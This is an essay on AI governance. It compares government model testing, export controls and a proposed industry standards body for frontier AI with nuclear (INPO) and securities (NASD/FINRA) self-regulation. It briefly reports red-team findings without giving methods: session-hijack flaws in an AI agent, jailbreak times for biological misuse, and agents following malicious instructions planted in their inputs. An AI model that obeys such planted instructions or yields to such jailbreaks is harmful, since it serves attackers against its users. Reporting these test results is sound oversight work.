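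### What government testers receive

A government agency doesn't need developers as customers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both began testing frontier models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys developers about safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as final release candidates. It listed both agencies among the testers it had worked with.

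Some of this access is extensive. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had given the British institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models without the usual refusals, and the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. Anthropic said it had given the British and American agencies several versions of its own defences, including unprotected ones for comparison. The American agency found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

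So the British institute has studied the defences of two direct competitors more closely than either could study the other's. It can share general findings from this work without identifying any developer. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one unnamed model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. Developers could learn from this that stronger defences were achievable, but not how to build them.

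The law gives these secrets some protection. An American official who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed. Freedom-of-information laws in both countries let officials withhold confidential business information, though in Britain they usually have to weigh the public interest in releasing it. These laws restrict disclosure far more than use. An official barred from telling OpenAI how good Anthropic's next model is may still be able to use that knowledge when drafting a rule or negotiating a contract.

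Staff also change jobs. Paul Christiano led AI safety work at the American agency when it was testing models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He also founded the research centre from which METR grew. What he learned about Anthropic's models in 2024 is probably useless to a competitor by now, but someone who moved sooner could bring a competitor useful information. Agencies could require officials who have tested a developer's unreleased model to wait a year before joining one of its rivals.

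### Why an agency without a product still has a stake

Governments buy AI as well as evaluate it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic later refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Scientists at CAISI may well have kept testing Anthropic's models as before, but they work for the same president, so Anthropic could reasonably wonder who else would read the results.

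Governments also want their own country's companies to win. In autumn 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The commerce secretary presented the results as evidence of American dominance. The measurements may be sound. An agency with this outlook could still treat OpenAI and Google alike, but it could hardly act as an honest broker in an exchange that included DeepSeek.

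Britain in some ways resembles the foreign judges whom Simmel's Italian cities preferred, because it has less reason than the United States to care which American company wins. But it isn't indifferent, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and in 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered the use of AI in public services. A minister who hopes a company will build a new data centre might not welcome a harsh report about that company.

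A regulator has a more obvious stake, since it may have to punish violations it finds. The British institute has no such power, but the European AI Office helps enforce the European Union's AI law. METR earns a small part of its income from advising that office on how to assess loss-of-control risks, and the British institute also donates to METR. These payments don't necessarily bias METR towards a developer, but a company that gives METR inside access should know which governments support it, and METR should say whether anything it learns there could reach them.

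### Eighteen days of export controls

A government can use export controls to keep a company's product out of foreign markets. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were under such controls for 18 days in June 2026. Fortune reports that the controls followed from a jailbreak found by Amazon, a competitor, and not by a government tester.

The case still matters to government testers because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The department also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers most American controls on exports of commercial technology. A developer that confides in CAISI is therefore sharing information with the department that can stop its sales abroad. The Federal Aviation Administration was in a similar position when it asked pilots to report their mistakes and got no reports.

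The potential losses could easily discourage a company from telling the government about a flaw. If a new model earns $30 million a day abroad, eighteen days of controls would cost its developer $540 million. If reporting the flaw raises the chance of those controls by 2 percentage points, the expected cost of reporting is $10.8 million, and the developer's lawyers may suggest fixing the flaw first.

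But keeping quiet is risky too, as Anthropic's experience shows. Suppose a competitor has a 20% chance of finding the same flaw and telling the government, and such reports lead to controls half the time. The silent developer then faces a 10% chance of losing its foreign sales, with no opportunity to explain how it was handling the problem. A developer that expects its rivals to look hard for flaws and report them would do better to go to the government first.

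That pressure towards honesty also gives each developer a way to hurt the others. A company could report a competitor's flaw sincerely and still benefit from the 18 days in which foreign customers had to look elsewhere. The government can't do much about motives, but before acting it could check whether the flaw is unusual by trying the same requests on the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. If those models gave similar help, controls on Anthropic alone would punish it for having a competitor whose researchers were good at finding flaws. In an emergency, the government might have time only for a quick comparison before imposing controls, and could do a full one while they were in force.

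A government tester that finds a model could help someone build a weapon also should not keep quiet to seem neutral. Even NASA's confidential reporting scheme for pilots made an exception for crimes. CAISI could publish a threshold of danger above which it will report findings to export officials, promise that lesser findings will stay with its testers, and inform the developer whenever it passes something on. A later commerce secretary could quickly withdraw that promise, so developers would have more reason to trust it if Congress wrote it into law.

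## Industry bodies that can punish their members

An evaluator that catches a developer breaking a rule can publish the violation or stop working with the developer. The Frontier Model Forum has announced no penalty for a member that misuses a rival's report. Suppose a member could gain $10 million by using such a report to improve its product, with a 20% chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million to outweigh the gain on average. Losing access to a small information exchange would probably cost the member much less, so a body that could impose fines or block a product's release would deter misuse better.

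Rivals would also have more to gain from controlling such a body. Economists call a regulator "captured" when it serves the companies it regulates instead of the public, and a body that only forwards jailbreaks is hardly worth capturing. But suppose a body can stop a developer from releasing a model for a month, the model would have earned $600 million in that time, and one rival would gain a tenth of the lost sales. A wrong ruling is then worth $60 million to that rival, twenty times the Forum's revenue in 2025.

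The American nuclear and brokerage industries have both run bodies with power over their members for decades, and their experiences have been very different.

### How the nuclear industry grades its plants

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor partly melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake but caught it in time. Nobody had made sure that the crew at Three Mile Island knew about it. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

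INPO is an intermediary as well as an inspector. It collects reports of failures and near misses, works out which ones matter and sends the lessons to every plant. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities. The team watches the staff at work for a couple of weeks, and INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant. Its power comes mostly from who else learns about a bad grade:

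- Other chief executives learn of it at a closed annual meeting. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO for the book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes INPO's president showing the whole room how each company's plants had done.
- The industry's mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
- A utility's own directors may hear from INPO if its managers ignore the criticism.
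- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can close the plant.

INPO used nearly all of this at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant in Pennsylvania. By Rees's account, INPO had criticised its management for years, and the company kept promising to improve. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company wrote a recovery plan, which INPO thought would leave the same management culture in place. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. Within months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had taken early retirement. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, and the plant stayed shut until 1989.

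INPO's supporters and critics can both cite this case. INPO evidently knew about the bad management long before the NRC acted, but that didn't help while the plant was open and earning money. However, the NRC's inspectors mostly checked whether a plant followed the rules, while INPO sent its verdict to the people at the top. It is hard to imagine a federal agency forcing out a company's two most senior executives with a letter. Rees compares the NRC to a gorilla in the closet, which INPO seldom has to mention because every utility knows it is there.

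American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and nearly 90% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the NRC also imposed many new rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained twenty years of experience. Both INPO's teams and the NRC's inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

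### Why utilities could afford to be frank

Most American utilities of the time were local monopolies, so customers in Pennsylvania could not switch to a plant in Ohio that had improved. In the earlier model of security findings, a member that helps a rival loses a fraction *L* of the rival's gain. For these utilities *L* was close to zero, and perhaps negative, because another meltdown anywhere might have closed every reactor in the country. That is why Rees called them hostages of each other. The low *L* also explains how INPO could put one utility's engineers on the team inspecting another. Doing the same at an AI developer about to release a model would be reckless.

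From the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that sold power at market prices took over nearly half of American reactors. In 2014 the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the others and found no sign that safety had got worse. INPO also kept working. This is only mildly encouraging for AI, because reactor owners sell the same electricity as every other power producer, at a price they barely affect, so they still lose almost nothing when another reactor improves.

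AI developers are also affected by each other's troubles, but less than utilities are. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that OpenAI had to make significant changes to its Sol model before release around the time the government put export controls on Anthropic's models. So alarm about one company can spread to another. But OpenAI could gain Anthropic's customers while the controls lasted, whereas a utility didn't gain customers when a neighbour's plant closed.

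The legal scholar Saule Omarova looked for the same sense of shared fate in banking after the 2008 crisis. *Wall Street as Community of Fate* (2011) argues for making the industry responsible for preventing crises, but concedes that financial firms lack good incentives to do it. Stockbrokers had by then shown what can happen when the members of a self-regulating body compete with each other.

### A market that policed its own dealers

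The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) was a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run or industry-funded body that sets rules for its members and can punish breaches. Congress authorised such bodies in 1938, and NASD began work the next year under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. It could fine or expel stockbrokers. In 1971 it also opened a stock market, Nasdaq, so the same association ran the market and policed the dealers who traded on it.

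Those dealers bought shares at one price, sold them at a slightly higher one, and earned the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s they quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest usual spread was 12.5 cents. If every dealer in a stock avoided the odd eighths (one-eighth, three-eighths and so on), the narrowest possible spread became 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 instead of $125.

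The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 1991 quotes for 100 of the most heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, though such quotes were common for comparable stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. Christie and Schultz asked in their 1994 article whether the dealers were tacitly colluding. Newspapers reported the finding in May of that year, and the next day dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began using odd eighths freely. Spreads in those stocks fell by almost half.

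Sanford Grossman, Merton Miller and colleagues objected in 1997 that prices cluster on round numbers in many markets where nobody colludes. That is true, and a pattern in prices doesn't prove an agreement. But their objection doesn't easily explain why the clustering disappeared from some of the market's biggest stocks within a day of the news.

In August 1996 the SEC published its investigators' findings, which were based partly on recordings of traders' telephone calls. Dealers had followed a shared convention on quotes. When someone broke it, others called to complain, and some refused to trade with the offender. NASD had known about the convention by 1990 but took no effective action.

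NASD had been far more energetic in pursuing small firms that used its automatic system for small orders to trade at prices the big dealers had been slow to update. These trades cost the big dealers money. The SEC concluded that the big dealers had too much influence over NASD, and that NASD had applied its admission standards inconsistently. Some of the small firms were breaking the system's rules, but NASD chose which rule-breakers to pursue in a way that suited its most powerful members.

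The SEC censured NASD and made it spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The dealers paid investors about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit.

### From NASD to FINRA

In 1995, a committee under the former senator Warren Rudman recommended that the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) separate its regulation of brokers from its operation of the Nasdaq market. NASD put the two in different subsidiaries in 1996, sold off Nasdaq from 2000, and in 2007 merged its enforcement staff with those of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokers still pay for FINRA, but members of the public outnumber industry members on its board, and the SEC must approve most of its rules.

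FINRA can investigate, judge and fine brokers, and bar them from the business. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC gradually took more control over how private regulators use such powers, and accepts that some of this was justified. A federal appeals court also favored more SEC oversight in November 2024, when it ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't hold that much government power unsupervised.

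Separation removed the conflict of interest behind the 1996 scandal, but the regulator could still fail. In 2009 FINRA's own review found that it had missed several chances to expose Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. The SEC had also missed chances to expose it.

### A FINRA for AI

In April 2026 Mark Thomas proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI on FINRA's model. Google adopted the structure in June, as Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts. Then in July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which made the idea famous. Hassabis's version would work like this:

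1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. A model that passes the threshold counts as frontier, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are open for anyone to download.
2. Developers of such models voluntarily hand them over for testing up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for abilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories.
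4. Once the tests have proved themselves, passing them becomes a legal condition of release in the United States.
5. If the danger is serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

Industry would provide most of the funding. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Models below the threshold, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

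Hassabis wanted the body working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Rivals quickly supported the idea. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed it, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman praised it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a federal agency, like the one for aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

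Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations note. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the new body would report to the SEC. Claims Journal adds that nobody had settled how to pay for the body, what it would test, or what the SEC would do.

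The plan then stalled. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, says the plan stalled after opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. These explanations are compatible, since the opposition may have influenced administration officials. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

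### What the three companies are planning

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

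Most of the detail comes from people who would not give their names.

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI, on the record |
| Its name, its launch date and its independence from government | Unnamed sources |
| It would support outside testing of models before release | Unnamed sources |
| It would write rules for reporting safety and security incidents | Unnamed sources |
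| It would turn developers' voluntary promises into specific standards | Unnamed sources |
| It would certify outside auditors | Unnamed sources |
| Whom it can punish, and how | No information |

The people considered for chief executive, chair and similar posts reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) relayed a claim that the companies had approached Krishnan about the top job. But 李 cautions that some people on the list had not yet been contacted and some may no longer be in the running.

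SAFA's possible scientific advisers would have conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes founded METR, which would presumably want SAFA's certificate as an auditor. Paul Christiano advises CAISI, the government's testing centre, and is on the OpenAI Foundation's board, while SAFA would be judging OpenAI. Both know the subject better than almost anyone, but they would have to recuse themselves fairly often.

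By early December 2026 the companies had apparently announced neither a launch nor a charter. Three matters seem to be open.

SAFA could expel a company that fails a test or ignores a standard, or withdraw its certificate, but this would hurt only if customers, insurers or governments cared about the certificate. FINRA's expulsions hurt because Congress made membership nearly essential for brokers. Three AI developers can't do that for themselves. If they agreed not to deal with anyone who lacked the certificate, they would risk an antitrust case over exclusion. SAFA would also lack FINRA's partial protection from antitrust law, which depends on the SEC's supervision. Without that protection, SAFA probably couldn't coordinate a slowdown, the most ambitious part of Hassabis's plan, unless Congress acts.

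The sources expected Meta and many developers of open models to stay outside SAFA's first round of assessments, but SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Nobody has said who may join SAFA or who votes. If only the founders have votes, a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic would leave the decision to Google, which owns part of Anthropic.

Testing by SAFA would overlap with CAISI's. Some people in the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up and wanted SAFA to add its own tests. Those tests could be useful, but if SAFA also certifies independent testers, it will be competing with the companies it certifies. NASD had a similar conflict when it both ran a market and policed it.

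### Would a private body be trusted and act quickly?

Supporters of private governance argue that companies will show a private body things they would hide from a regulator, and that a private body can keep up with the technology. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes the second argument on the grounds that AI moves faster than federal rulemaking.

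Under Dean Ball's 2025 framework, the government would license private bodies to set standards for AI developers. A developer that joined one and met its standards would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. If the body let a member get away with breaking its rules, the government could revoke the licence, and every member would lose the protection. This would artificially put developers in the position of the nuclear utilities, because each would suffer from another's carelessness. The design is clever, but the threat may be weak, because members would know that a government might hesitate to punish five careful companies for a sixth's violations.

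Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has published a related argument for mutual regulation. In this argument, AI risk is a collective action problem, in which each company might take more care if it were sure its rivals would too. A federally supervised industry body could provide that assurance because it can bind all the companies at once.

INPO's experience supports the claim about secrets. Utilities let its teams watch their control rooms and told it about their mistakes, on the understanding that it would keep the reports private. In 1992 a federal appeals court helped protect that privacy by letting the NRC withhold reports that INPO had voluntarily given it. INPO's grades affect only insurance premiums and reputations, which may be why utilities tell it about their mistakes. Companies would probably report fewer mistakes to a body that could block a $600 million release,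 as the aviation regulator found with pilots. SAFA's rules for incident reports would face this problem if the same staff read the reports and decided the penalties.

The claim about speed is weaker. INPO knew for years that Peach Bottom was badly run, and NASD knew about the quoting convention for about four years before two professors made it public. Both bodies had the expertise and access to identify the problems early, but they acted late because acting meant confronting the members who funded them. A private AI body could certainly rewrite a test faster than a federal agency could, but these two histories give little reason for confidence that it would fail a founding member's flagship model the week before launch.

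### Would the founders write rules that suit themselves?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails but objecting to who writes them. Like Meta, Cohere has its own interest here, since it competes with these companies.

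The founders could gain an advantage without cheating. Suppose testing a model costs $20 million in staff and computing. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion a year, but 20% for a newcomer with $100 million. Hassabis's exemption for models below the threshold would spare most newcomers, but not a small company that builds a very good model. The Chinese start-up Moonshot released one in July, Kimi K3, that rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic.

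Open models are the hardest case. Hassabis would have developers work with the body to fix critical weaknesses found after release. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can do this overnight, but one that has released the weights can't repair the copies people have downloaded. The same rule therefore burdens open developers much more. It may still be right, because a dangerous model is more dangerous when nobody can recall it. The founders, who mostly sell access to closed models, would make that argument sincerely but would also profit from it, much like the steel-conduit makers who thought plastic pipes were a fire risk.

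INPO's history is little evidence either way about this worry, because all the nuclear utilities belonged from the start, there were hardly any newcomers, and nobody gained by making a neighbour's plant more expensive to run. NASD's history supports the worry fairly well. The big dealers had the most influence, and enforcement fell hardest on the small firms that were costing them money. NASD could do this without unfair rules by choosing which rules to enforce.

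If Meta and the open developers join only after the founders have written the standards, they will be in roughly the same position as those small firms. Seats for open-source representatives would help, and Hassabis proposed some. The reports on SAFA mention none, though its planners may not have decided on this yet.

### How much would public oversight help?

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more cynical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

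The Peach Bottom nuclear plant is good evidence that an industry body needs a public regulator with real power behind it. Criticism from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had shut the plant. The regulator also can't hand its own responsibilities to the industry body. Congress had told the NRC to write binding rules on training, but in the 1980s the NRC relied on INPO to accredit training programmes instead. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that this didn't meet Congress's requirement.

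For SAFA, the closest thing to the NRC would be an agency that could stop a release based on its own evidence. CAISI tests models but can't block their release, and the SEC knows a lot about brokers but very little about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The Commerce Department showed in June that it can stop foreign sales within days. Export controls are a crude tool, but they probably give the developers some of the fear that the NRC gave the utilities.

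Public oversight did much less for NASD's customers. The SEC supervised NASD throughout the period when dealers kept their spreads wide, and it acted after newspapers had reported the practice. An overseer that relies on what a private body chooses to send it may learn only what that body is willing to admit. Closer government control isn't an obvious remedy either, because the government has a stake in which companies win.

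Christie and Schultz could catch the dealers because quotes were on record and anyone with the database could count the odd eighths. Most of what SAFA would handle has to stay secret, so outside researchers could not do the same for AI unless SAFA published some figures. It could list how many days each company's models waited for a verdict, how many failed the first time, and how often it granted an exception. If the founders' models waited 10 days on average and everyone else's waited 30, somebody would notice, and SAFA would have to explain the difference, which might have an innocent cause.
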